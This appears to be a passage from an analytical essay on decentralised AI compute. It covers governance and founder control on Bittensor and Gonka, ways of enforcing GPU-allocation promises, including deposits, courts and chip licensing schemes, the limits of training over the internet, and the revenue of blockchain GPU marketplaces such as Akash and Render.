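Stake influences who gets paid on Bittensor, but it doesn't give holders a vote on changes to the network's own program. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind the network, controls those changes through three keys, and there is no voting on the blockchain. According to an older Bittensor guide, a proposal also used to need a majority in a senate of large holders, but the developers have since removed the senate.

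They plan a replacement with two stages. In the first, two of the three keyholders would have to approve a proposal within seven days. In the second, the proposal would take effect automatically unless at least 51% of a group of up to 32 large validators and subnet owners objected within a day or two. At most 20 selected people could make proposals. The system was not yet running in June 2026, according to Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, and Bittensor's *Releases* doesn't list it among the upgrades up to October. Even after launch, the second stage will add no check on the three keyholders until the 32 seats have members.

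Covenant AI, one of the network's best-known developers, left in April 2026 over this question. Its founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the three keys and had punished Covenant by suspending its subnets' rewards and selling its tokens, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend rewards. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets, which changed their rewards as anyone else's trades would. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) noted that he did not answer the claim about the keys.

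Dare's main accusation remains unproven. But even by Steeves's own account, a large investor has considerable power, because rewards depend on token prices and the investor can move those prices by selling.

On the evening of Covenant's exit, Steeves promised a new system in which control of a subnet would depend on locked tokens, and it arrived in July. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) explains that a subnet more than a year old goes to the key with the largest long-term commitment of tokens, once all such commitments total more than 10% of the subnet's outstanding tokens. In August the developers changed the conditions again, so that a single key needs 18%. One August upgrade made takeovers cheaper, and the next made them more expensive. Anyone who had planned a business around the July rule had no vote on these changes and had to start again.

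### Votes by measured compute on Gonka

According to Adebayo's *Who Owns The Future Of Compute?*, David and Daniil Liberman founded Gonka, a network for AI computing, with the aim that no founder, investor or company could decide its future alone. Only "hosts", who run the machines, can vote. In each epoch, a period of about a day, the network tests the hosts' GPUs and gives each host voting weight based on the results. A fifth of this weight counts automatically, and the rest counts only if the host locks up coins as collateral.

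The project team runs three hosts, called "Genesis Guardians", whose votes, unlike other hosts', don't depend on how much computing they do. Together, the guardians get a third as much voting power as all the other hosts combined, or 25% of the total. This boost protects a young network, which an attacker could otherwise take over cheaply. It ends when the network's total power reaches 15 million units, which is still a long way off, according to Gonka's *Voting Power, Genesis Guardians and Delegation*.

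The guardians' 25% of voting power is too little to pass a proposal alone, as Gonka's documentation notes, but they can pass one if hosts with another 8.4% vote, even if all those hosts vote against it. Gonka's *Proposals* sets the quorum at 33.4% of all voting power and then requires only a simple majority of the votes cast, so the guardians would win by about three to one. The opponents could defeat the proposal by not voting, because it would then fail for lack of a quorum.

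Low turnout is a realistic danger. Some people who run machines don't hold the key that carries their votes. In March, Gonka's *Announcements* (2026) advised them to ask the key's owner for permission before an upcoming vote. The Libermans told Adebayo that they had avoided delegation because it helps power to concentrate in pools, but Gonka's list of eligible voters includes people who delegate coins to a host.

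Gonka still limits its founders more than Bittensor does. Gonka's hosts can outvote the guardians if enough of them vote, whereas Bittensor's token holders cannot vote against whoever holds the three keys. Gonka also sets a numerical threshold at which the team's privilege ends. Project Liberty observes that blockchain communities often promise to decentralise without a clear public definition of the goal. However, Gonka's hosts can vote to change the threshold, and the guardians can take part in that vote.

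### What a deposit covers

Even when a rule is fairly controlled, an owner may break it if the gain exceeds the penalty. Suppose an owner has locked $50,000 in a contract and promised researchers time on 64 GPUs. A company then offers $2 more per GPU-hour than the programme pays. Diverting the machines to the company for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, brings in an extra $128,000. Even if the contract takes the whole deposit, the owner is $78,000 better off.

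The extra income is $128 an hour, so it exceeds the $50,000 deposit after 391 hours, or just over 16 days. That deposit is enough if the marketplace is certain to detect the diversion within two weeks. If the marketplace has only an even chance of detecting a diversion of 1,000 hours, it needs a deposit of more than $256,000. By the same calculation, an owner of 10,000 GPUs would have to deposit $40 million, which the owner couldn't then spend on machines.

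Deposits in tokens can also lose value at the wrong moment. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of Covenant's announcement, which would have reduced a $50,000 deposit to about $42,000. A large fraud on a network could well lower the price of its token, which would shrink the penalty for the fraud.

Gonka's *Collateral* describes a working system that takes part of a host's deposit for false results or downtime but has no penalty for serving the wrong customer. A host can also withdraw its collateral and get it back after one epoch, so an owner who receives a better offer on Monday could leave with the full deposit by about Wednesday. These terms are reasonable for a market in which owners come and go, but they can't enforce a year-long promise.

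The amounts seem to be tiny as well. In the documentation's example, a host with a weight of 1,000 has to lock 3,360 "ngonka". That unit is probably a billionth of a coin, and if so, even a network with 15 million units of weight would have to lock only a twentieth of one coin. The example may use the wrong unit, but Gonka describes current collateral levels as "relatively small".

A deposit deters only owners who are motivated by money. A laboratory that badly wants to train a forbidden model, or a government that wants to help it, may accept losing a deposit of $50,000 or even $40 million.

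### Courts, data centres, vendors and governments

A court can go beyond the deposit and award damages, freeze a bank account or order the sale of an owner's equipment. The signed entries on a ledger would help the researchers prove what the owner had promised. But the researchers need a named defendant with assets in a country where the judgment can be enforced, and many marketplaces identify providers only by a blockchain address. At October's rent of $2.74 an hour, the lost hours are worth about $175,000, and a lawsuit abroad could easily cost much of that. If the owner had promised the hours as a gift, the case might fail. English courts, for instance, generally don't enforce a promise for which the other side gave nothing, unless the owner made it in a formal deed.

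The company that runs the data centre can act much faster. It can cut the power, disconnect the network or refuse to let the owner take the GPUs away. Many owners rent space in somebody else's building, so this company may be independent of them. However, the owner is its customer, and it has no reason to side with the researchers unless a contract or a court order requires it. A marketplace would need an agreement with every data centre where its providers keep machines. If a cloud company owns both the GPUs and the building, there is no separate data centre company to make an agreement with.

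Nvidia controls the software updates, spare parts and repairs that a GPU needs over its life. Withholding them punishes an owner slowly, because a working GPU keeps running on its existing software. Refusing to sell an owner more GPUs is a stronger threat, and Nvidia used its control over future supply when it told partner clouds to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. An owner who hopes to buy another 10,000 GPUs next year would lose far more from a refusal than from forfeiting a deposit. But Nvidia decides when to use this power, and a university cannot order it to act or appeal if it refuses.

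Governments can refuse export licences, seize goods and prosecute smugglers. Ansari notes that US controls on sales to China also cover chipmaking machines, including lithography systems from the Dutch company ASML. This gives the US government influence far beyond its borders. But export law only restricts who may receive a chip. It doesn't oblige an owner in Malaysia to give researchers a quarter of the chip's hours. A country that wanted to enforce such a promise would need its own law.

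Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcement to taxation, where an employer can withhold tax before paying wages or the tax office can try to collect arrears later. Courts mostly work the second way. They act after somebody has noticed a breach and complained, when the hours of hardware time are already lost.

### Chips that stop without permission

Some researchers want to build enforcement into the chip, so that it needs renewed permission to keep running. In one version, the process would work as follows:

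1. The factory stores a licensing authority's public key in the chip's permanent memory.
2. The chip receives an allowance of computing, which shrinks as it works.
3. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a fresh random number, and the authority signs a new licence containing that number.
4. The chip checks the signature and continues. If no valid licence arrives, it stops.

Ansari describes a design that puts thousands of small security blocks on the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Each block can stop an essential part of the chip from working, so an attacker has to defeat many of them. However, all of them are vulnerable to an attacker with the right laboratory equipment.

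In another design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a separate secure processor sits beside the AI chip and monitors everything that goes in and out of it. Both are inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The guarantee is "flexible" because the secure processor can run different rules. It could count operations, restrict which other chips the AI chip may work with, or save parts of the AI chip's memory so that an inspector can compare them with the declared job. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who gets through it has defeated the whole system. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much this monitoring would slow the chip down.

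The cheapest option would adapt the performance counters already in H100s. Engineers designed these to find faults, and firmware can access them, so they would offer little protection against a determined owner.

Estimates of when this hardware could be ready differ. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one FlexHEG version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari reported an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and four more years for them to spread widely. Part of the difference may be that adding an enclosure to a finished chip is a smaller task than redesigning the chip. Ansari still classes counting operations inside chips as a research problem. Until such hardware is common, inspectors with access to the buildings that house the chips would have to do much of its work.

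For the owner of 64 GPUs, losing a licence would hurt much more than losing the deposit, because at October's price the GPUs earn about $29,000 a week, or $1.5 million a year. The threat of losing the licence can deter the owner from diverting the GPUs, but stopping them after a diversion doesn't give the researchers their missing hours. Someone also has to report the diversion to the authority, because the chip has no record of which customer was supposed to use it.

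### Buterin's weekly signatures

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) proposed a licensing scheme that could stop most of the world's AI hardware at once. It would let governments cut available compute by 90–99% for one or two years if AI seemed close to causing a catastrophe. Industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, would contain a trusted chip that needs weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any body refused to sign, the hardware would stop.

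Every device would receive the same signatures, so the three bodies could not let one owner continue while stopping another. Buterin considers this important because laws that order a shutdown tend to acquire exemptions for the armed forces. His only mention of a blockchain is a suggestion, in brackets, that the hardware could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had been published on one. Everyone else could then copy them, so the three bodies could not sign in secret and give the signatures only to a favoured army.

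The scheme therefore can't enforce an allocation rule. The researchers with the missing hours need a penalty that affects 64 GPUs and no others. Licensing each chip separately would make that possible, but it would also let the authority choose who may compute, which is the power Buterin wants to rule out. Using chip licences for allocation requires trusting somebody with that power.

Requiring all three signatures also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If each body fails to sign one week in a thousand, independently of the others, there is a 14% chance that hardware around the world stops by mistake at least once in a given year. If any two of the three signatures are enough, the chance falls below one in 6,000. But two bodies could then keep the hardware running even if the third saw a danger and refused to sign.

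Buterin would use the idea only if rules on legal liability proved too weak. He calls both approaches stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

### Whether every remedy brings back a central party

Critics of ledger-based allocation say that every effective means of enforcement restores the central authority that a blockchain was supposed to replace. They are right when the promise is as large as the use of 64 GPUs for a year. A ledger can do very little to enforce such a promise without a judge, a data-centre operator, Nvidia or the Commerce Department, none of whom needs a ledger to act against the owner.

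The criticism is much weaker for short rentals. A renter who pays by the hour risks only one hour's rent. A provider that diverts 64 GPUs for that hour gains $128 but risks losing a $50,000 deposit, which can deter it without a court or Nvidia if audits catch diversions often enough. A marketplace therefore needs no central enforcer if the gain from one breach is small and detection is quick. Long training runs on large clusters rarely meet either condition.

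Defenders reply that a public record still exposes breaches, even if others have to punish them. The dispute over Covenant supports them in part. Outsiders could see Steeves's token sales, and he acknowledged that "visibility is impossible to avoid" in his position. Since July, Bittensor's release process has also checked that the program the keyholders sign is identical to the published build, which makes it harder for them to make a secret change. But the ledger could not show why Steeves sold, or whether one person directs all three keys. It reveals even less about a machine owner who diverts a GPU to a second customer, because nothing about that customer appears on the ledger unless somebody reports it.

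Public exposure also restrains owners only if somebody can act on it. Covenant could take its work elsewhere, and investors could sell their tokens. A university that depends on donated computing hours can publish its complaint, but it may have nowhere else to go.

Defenders also reply that several signatories can share the authority. This can work for upgrades. On Base, a blockchain started by the American crypto exchange Coinbase, nine of twelve separate organisations must approve each upgrade, according to Base's *Security Council*. Coinbase is one of the twelve and cannot force through or block an upgrade alone. But who holds the keys matters more than how many there are. Bittensor's three keys all belong to one foundation, and one project team runs Gonka's three guardians. Even Base looks for members with "strong alignment" with its mission, so its council may be less independent than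 its size suggests.

Chip licences could have several signatories too, since a chip can check three signatures as easily as one. Today's means of enforcement are a building's power supply, Nvidia's order book and American export law, and control of these is much harder to share. Shared licences would also depend on the manufacturer, which would have to install the signatories' keys in every chip and add no secret key of its own. Inspectors could check this by opening a random sample of chips, but they would need access to the factory, and the host government could refuse them entry.

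## What scattered GPUs can and cannot run

Even if every owner keeps its promises, the GPUs that a rule assigns may be in the wrong places for the job. A university can train a large model on 64 GPUs in one data centre, but if they were in 64 private homes, an ordinary training program would leave them idle almost all the time, waiting for data from one another.

### Memory and connections

A model must fit in memory to run. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB, while an H100 has 80 GB of memory and many gaming cards have 24 GB or less. Training needs far more memory, because the GPUs also store a correction for each parameter and a record of earlier corrections. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, or about 1.1 TB for this model, which fills 14 H100s before they process any text.

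GPUs that share a model have to exchange data constantly, and the connections between them differ enormously in speed. The last column shows how long each connection takes to transfer 140 GB.

| Connection | Typical speed | Delay | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between GPUs in one server | 1 terabyte per second | about a microsecond | 0.14 seconds |
| Between servers in a data centre | 200–400 gigabits per second | a few microseconds | 2.8–5.6 seconds |
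| Fast internet line | 1 gigabit per second | tens of milliseconds | 19 minutes |
| Home connection, upload | 60 megabits per second | tens of milliseconds | 5.2 hours |

The speed within a server comes from Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, the data-centre figures from Verda's *Datacenter-as-a-Computer (DaaC) and the Path to Global-DaaC for LLM Training*, and the home upload speed from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A faster line doesn't remove the delay caused by distance. According to Decentralised.co, a signal takes about 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, thousands of times longer than a round trip between two servers in the same building.

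In the simplest kind of shared training, every participant holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. After each step they average their corrections so the copies stay identical. Suppose a step takes ten seconds of calculation and the participants then exchange 140 GB. The GPUs are busy 78% of the time at 400 gigabits per second, but less than 1% of the time at 1 gigabit per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

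### Fewer and smaller exchanges

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets participants work alone for much longer:

1. Every participant starts with the same model.
2. Each one trains its own copy for up to 500 steps without contacting the others.
3. Each one calculates how far every parameter has moved and sends these changes.
4. The participants average the changes, use them to update the shared model and start again.

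Exchanging 140 GB every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the average 500-fold, to 0.28 GB per step. At ten seconds per step, participants compute for 83 minutes and then spend 19 minutes on the exchange over a 1-gigabit line, so their GPUs are busy 82% of the time.

The drawback is that the copies drift apart, and averaging separately trained models doesn't give the same result as training one model on all the data. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as a tradeoff of the method. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one participant to eight did as much harm as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 participants, the harm would equal a sixfold cut in compute, though this is only an extrapolation. In some experiments, however, DiLoCo has matched or beaten ordinary training on the same compute budget.

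Participants can also shrink what they send. SparseLoCo, a successor to DiLoCo, divides the changes into groups of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its rough size and 12 bits for its position, so a group takes 896 bits. Sending the full group at the usual 32 bits per number would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Each participant saves what it left out and adds it to later rounds.

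These methods still require every participant to hold the whole model. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each machine only a few of the model's layers. Each machine processes its layers and passes the intermediate results to the next, so a gaming card can help train a model far too big for its memory. But the machines have to exchange data during every step. In Snewin's example, a model with 7.5 billion parameters is split into 32 stages, and each stage sends 67 MB to the next. At 100 megabits per second, each transfer takes about 5 seconds, and one pass through the model takes nearly three minutes. Pluralis, the start-up that Snewin writes for, changed the model's design so that the intermediate results compress about 100-fold, which cuts each transfer to 0.05 seconds.

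Pipelines work more efficiently with larger models. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data sent between stages but quadruples the calculation, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

### The largest runs over the internet

Developers measure training text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, unrelated to blockchain tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each text token. The table uses this rule to estimate each run's compute, except for Marin, where it gives the project's own figure. Marin is a conventional run included for comparison, and its model uses only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each text token.

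| Run | Parameters | Text tokens | Machines | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants' machines | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (Templar) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 17 groups of at least 8 B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s | 7 × 10²⁰ |
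| Pluralis-13B | 13 billion | 62 billion | Home GPUs and cloud machines | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Marin | 535 billion | 18 trillion | 792 GPUs in 11 connected racks | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |

Covenant-72B is the most substantial of the internet runs. Covenant AI, which later left Bittensor, trained it on its Templar subnet and announced the result in March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report that anyone with enough hardware could take part. A validator tested whether each participant's changes improved the model and rejected those that seemed useless or copied. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on different data, so comparing the scores doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI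 449*, thought users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

The participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took 70 seconds to exchange their changes, so their GPUs were busy 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues say downloads were limited to 500 megabits per second, but this is hard to reconcile with a 70-second exchange. One participant's compressed changes come to about 2 GB, so downloading 19 sets at that speed would take ten minutes. The numbers roughly fit if the limit was 500 mega*bytes* per second. In that case participants had connections of about four gigabits per second, which are normal in a data centre but rare in a home.

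The 94.5% figure also leaves out rejected work. In each round, an average of 24.4 participants submitted changes to the model and the run used those from 16.9 of them, so about 31% of submissions were wasted. The extra participants let the run replace anyone who dropped out. At least 70 registered identities contributed over the whole run, though some may have belonged to the same owner.

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but it processed only a thousandth as much text. Cruz's *Orion-100B* presents the run as a test of the system. Training lasted about two days on single GPUs, each holding one of the model's 16 stages, and reached about 65% of the speed of GPUs in one data centre. That figure seems to cover only the training phases, which averaged 100 minutes and alternated with 22 minutes of synchronisation. If so, the overall speed was closer to 53%. Cruz also points out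 that renting GPUs for one full copy of the model costs $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a participant in Covenant-72B. But the $50 rents eight B200s, which do about 3.6 times as many calculations as the sixteen A100s rented for $20. The A100s lower the cost of taking part but provide about 30% less computing per dollar, even before the slow connections reduce it further.

Pluralis has come closest to training on ordinary people's computers. It trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with more than 1,700 consumer GPUs and followed it in September 2026 with Pluralis-13B, which Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes as a systems test. The dashboard Pluralis' *Agora* shows that, in one snapshot of a later run, the company supplied 92% of the computing power. Outside contributors supplied the other 8%, about as much as a single B200. For the same computing power, the network processed 63% as much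 text as a server with eight H100s.

Nous Research and Prime Intellect have shifted towards improving existing models. Nous Research's Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the run mainly as a proof that the method worked. The company later adapted an existing 36-billion-parameter model on 24 sets of machines in different data centres. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that this was as fast as training in one place, and that the result did better on a set of tests than a version trained conventionally. The two versions used different training methods, so the better scores may have nothing to do with where the machines were.

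*INTELLECT-2* describes a reinforcement learning run that Prime Intellect opened to outside GPUs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Scattered machines can make the attempts separately while one cluster updates the model. Epoch AI counts more than 800 participating sets of machines. But Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a conventional cluster. The company now sells training tools and compute to more than 6,000 customers, according to its investor Intel Capital.

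Templar's old subnet has changed direction as well. In April BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a model more than ten times the size of Covenant-72B. By August the subnet had instead produced a model with 8.6 billion parameters, described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Each contestant trained a complete copy alone and submitted it, and the best copy became the starting point for everyone else. The model scored 75.3% on MMLU, although the organisers don't document whether test questions had leaked into the training data. This contest needs hardly any communication, but it wastes a lot of work, since only 203 of 2,163 challengers replaced the leading model.

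### The gap to the largest laboratories

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute behind Grok 4, which xAI had released that July. Covenant-72B, which was still in training at the time, used a similar amount. Compute for frontier training had been growing about fivefold a year. If that continued, frontier runs now use around 5,000 times as much compute as those internet runs.

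Epoch AI estimated that a leading data centre is only 300 times faster than Templar's network, which looks too low. At the speed Epoch gives for Templar, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days. The amount of text per round that Lidin and colleagues report implies a speed about 13 times lower, and so a gap of more than 4,000-fold.

Training over the internet had also been growing 20-fold a year, which would have let it catch up in five or six years. The 2026 runs broke that trend. Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, and no later run with a published total came close to Covenant-72B. In principle there is room to grow, since Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once gathered enough computing power to do in 100 days about 40 times the work that went into Covenant-72B. Bitcoin has attracted machines worth about $30 billion, but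 its miners don't have to wait for each other's results.

For a university group that wants to train a large model, one donor with 11 racks of connected hardware is more useful than thousands of people with gaming cards. One example is Marin, a project that began at Stanford University and publishes its data, code and training records as it goes. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), a charitable foundation of Jensen Huang and his wife donated the compute. The plan described in Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) would use more than five times the compute of Covenant-72B in about three months.

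### Which jobs fit

Most jobs need far less coordination than training a new model. Scattered GPUs are best suited to jobs whose pieces don't need to communicate with each other.

| Job | What has to cross the network | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering a film | The scene once, then finished frames | Very good |
| Processing many texts with a small model | Requests and answers | Very good |
| Adapting a small model | The model and examples, then the result | Good on one machine |
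| Attempts for reinforcement learning | Attempts, and frequent model updates | Good with compression |
| Live answers from a large model | Data between machines for every text token | Poor |
| Training a frontier model | Continual updates among many thousands of GPUs | Out of reach so far |

Suppose a film has 10,000 frames that each take five minutes to render. One GPU would take about 35 days, while 100 GPUs in 100 cities would take about eight hours, plus the time to download the scene. If one GPU fails, another can redo its frame. The main limit is memory, because each GPU has to hold the scene.

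Processing texts in batches works similarly. Lin and Zhang suggest a first market for home GPUs in data labelling, document translation and summarisation, and background tasks for AI agents. For these jobs, the customer can wait a few seconds and the model fits on one card. The Tom's Hardware article *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports that two new companies are also aiming at smaller open models. They will compete with Salad, which lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day.

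Reinforcement learning needs more bandwidth because the machines attempting the tasks must keep downloading the latest version of the model. In Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, a new 9 GB version appears roughly every ten minutes, and a typical home connection takes at least that long to download it. Pluralis therefore sends only the changes since the previous version.

Network delay limits how quickly scattered GPUs can produce live answers from a large model. If ten home computers each hold a tenth of the model and every transfer takes 20 milliseconds, each token takes at least a fifth of a second. Faster GPUs or more bandwidth would hardly help. Petals, an older volunteer system described in *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style*, produces up to six tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. That is fast enough for a short chat, but an AI agent that writes 10,000 tokens would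 need almost half an hour.

To be useful for large models, a ledger would have to record which GPUs are connected and how fast the connections are, and offer each connected group as a unit.

### Scattered machines and scattered owners

"Decentralised" can mean that the GPUs are in many places or that they belong to many people. Large companies already spread training over several sites that they control, mainly so that no single site has to supply all the electricity. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres about 1,000 km apart and now sells network equipment for this purpose, according to its *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric*. Google also keeps developing DiLoCo, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient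 Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a version meant to cope better with failures. None of this requires a blockchain, because one company decides what every machine does.

Conversely, GPUs with many owners may all be in ordinary data centres. Anyone with eight B200s could join Covenant-72B, but few people have that hardware at home. Orion-100B used 48 GPUs in five data centres, all in the United States, although Cruz describes it as globally distributed. Its operators rented the GPUs from several providers, and outsiders could not yet contribute their own machines.

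Ownership of the GPUs affects who controls the network, but what it can run depends on where they are. A marketplace could have many owners and still have good connections between GPUs if it let the owners place their servers in the same building. This would make it easier to train large models, but it would give the building's operator power over all the owners. Moving the GPUs into private homes would reduce that power but rule out most large jobs.

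### Electricity, failures and privacy

Someone who owns a GPU at home has already paid for it, so the main cost of renting it out is electricity. Lin and Zhang use prices from BeeNet, the small network mentioned earlier, which pays owners 5.6 cents per million text tokens. A 350-watt card that handles one request at a time produces about 100 text tokens per second. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 7.8 cents per million text tokens, so the owner loses money. If the card handles several requests at once, it may produce 400 text tokens per second, which lowers the cost to 1.9 cents per million. But many households pay much more for electricity, and at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour the card would have to produce more than 520 text tokens per second to break even.

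Home machines are also less reliable. People turn them off or want them back in the evening to play games. If three machines hold the same model and each is available 90% of the time, at least one should be available 99.9% of the time, provided they fail independently. Lin and Zhang warn that real failures often coincide, and owners in one time zone are likely to want their GPUs back at the same hours.

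Dropouts disrupt training more. Snewin reports that during Pluralis's large public run, machines disappeared so often while averaging their changes that some could exchange data with only 10% of the others. The network continued with incomplete averages and later corrected the copies that had drifted apart. The software also gave new machines work first to measure their speed, so the whole network slowed down when many of them were slow. Pluralis fixed this by putting new machines at the back of the queue. In June 2025, overload and attacks brought down Macrocosmos's first public network almost immediately after it launched.

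The owner of an ordinary machine can also read the data that a customer sends to it. A hospital couldn't safely use a stranger's gaming PC to summarise patient records, and a film studio might not want to send out an unreleased scene. Lin and Zhang propose sending jobs to outside machines only if the customer agrees, and keeping sensitive jobs on trusted hardware. Sealed-off areas on newer data-centre GPUs reduce the risk, but most home cards lack them.

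Model weights, the parameters a company has paid to train, are exposed in the same way. In a run like Covenant-72B, every participant holds a complete copy of the model. This is fine if the developers plan to publish the model anyway, but a company that wants to keep its model secret would be giving it to strangers. With a pipeline, each machine holds only some of the layers, so a thief would need copies from machines at every stage, which one owner could collect by running enough machines under different names.

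## The record of blockchain compute marketplaces

Blockchain marketplaces have been renting out other people's machines since 2018, and several now have paying customers for AI work, but most are still tiny. Renters on Akash, one of the best known, spent about $3.2 million in 2025. Aethir's renters paid $127.9 million that year, but monthly payments fell by 88% between September 2025 and November 2026.

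### From film frames to AI models

Golem, iExec and SONM sold tokens in 2016 and 2017 to fund similar plans for a worldwide computer made of idle machines. Golem opened to customers in 2018 with a service for rendering images, work that splits easily into separate frames. All three built on Ethereum, where the fee for recording a payment could exceed the price of a small job, and none became an important supplier of AI compute.

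The projects that followed looked for customers who already needed GPUs. Render grew out of OTOY, a graphics software company whose users were waiting for their films to render. Akash opened in 2020 as a market for ordinary servers and added GPUs in 2023. io.net began as a trading-systems company that needed more than 50 A100s, which cost over $80 per card per day. According to Solana Compass' *io.net*, the company switched to building a GPU network in June 2022. Aethir rents machines to game-streaming and AI companies. Chutes, a subnet on Bittensor, runs openly available models for paying customers.

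### One rental on Akash

Akash puts more of a rental on its ledger than most of its competitors do. Suppose a student wants an RTX 4090 for 50 hours:

1. She writes a file that lists the GPU, memory and software she needs and the most she will pay, say $0.50 an hour. She puts $20 into escrow on the blockchain.
2. Providers' software reads the request and bids below her limit. Three bids arrive, at $0.35, $0.40 and $0.48.
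3. She takes the bid at $0.40, because that provider has a better record than the cheapest one. Her choice creates a lease on the ledger.
4. She sends her program straight to the provider's server, without using the blockchain.
5. The escrow pays the provider $0.40 for every hour the lease stays open. The lease ends when she closes it, or after 50 hours, when the $20 runs out.

Renters on Akash choose which bid to accept, according to Akash's documentation and CoinMarketCap's *What is Akash Network (AKT)?*, although Binance describes the lowest bid as winning automatically.

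The escrow pays the provider for time, regardless of how well the machine performs. If the GPU runs at half speed, the provider still earns the full rate until the renter notices and closes the lease. Renters have also lost running jobs because their escrow ran out. In *2025 Year in Review*, a report for Akash, Javed calls this one of users' main frustrations and says that Akash now emails them a warning.

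Customers can also pay by card and sign in with a GitHub or Google account. A managed wallet then handles the blockchain transactions for them, so they don't need a private key. This is much easier for a company's engineers, but it puts an intermediary between the renter and the ledger.

### Burn and mint

Renters want a stable price in dollars, while investors in a network's token want renters to need the token. Until March 2026, Akash's renters could pay in a coin pegged to the dollar, so the network could grow without creating any demand for its own token, AKT. Akash then adopted a burn-and-mint scheme, which destroys tokens when a renter pays and creates new ones when a provider collects.

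According to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, a renter's payment buys AKT tokens on the open market, and the network burns them. The network then creates ACT, non-tradable internal credits worth $1 each, which the provider earns and exchanges for new AKT at that day's price. Suppose a renter spends $100 when one AKT costs $0.50. The network burns 200 AKT and creates 100 ACT. If AKT still costs $0.50 when the provider exchanges the credits, the provider gets 200 AKT and the total supply is unchanged. At $0.625 the provider gets 160 AKT, so the supply falls by 40, and at $0.40 the provider gets 250, so it rises by 50.

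Javed's *Q1 2026 Report* says the scheme made every workload "a deflationary event", but this is wrong whenever AKT loses value during a lease. Providers also have to pay for electricity in ordinary money, and if a provider sells its new AKT at once, the sale roughly cancels the renter's purchase.

Akash burned 53,520 AKT in the first nine days. Plisio's *Akash Network Explained* puts the supply at 292 million AKT and annual inflation at about 9%. At that rate, the network issued some 650,000 new tokens in the same nine days, about twelve times as many as it burned.

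Render has used burn-and-mint since 2023, with a looser link between burning and minting. According to DefiLlama, a website that adds up payments recorded on blockchains, jobs are priced in dollars. The network burns RENDER tokens worth 95% of the price, and the other 5% goes to OTOY outside the blockchain. Providers receive new tokens under a separate schedule, so in a slow month they can earn far more than customers spent. Wu found that Render was issuing more tokens than it burned, although the gap narrowed sharply in 2025.

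### What renters paid

Akash's most quoted figure, $5 million, is the total renters had spent on Akash by the end of the first quarter of 2026. Crouton Digital's *akt price outlook* mistakenly presents it as three months' spending. By Akash's own accounts, renters spent $1.38 million in 2024 and $3.15 million in 2025. TokenPost, citing a report by the crypto research firm Messari, gives lease revenue of $253,250 for the first quarter of 2026. These add up to about $4.8 million, which leaves about $0.2 million for all the years before 2024. The misreading is understandable, because Javed wrote that Akash "crossed an all-time high of $5 million" in the first 90 days of 2026.

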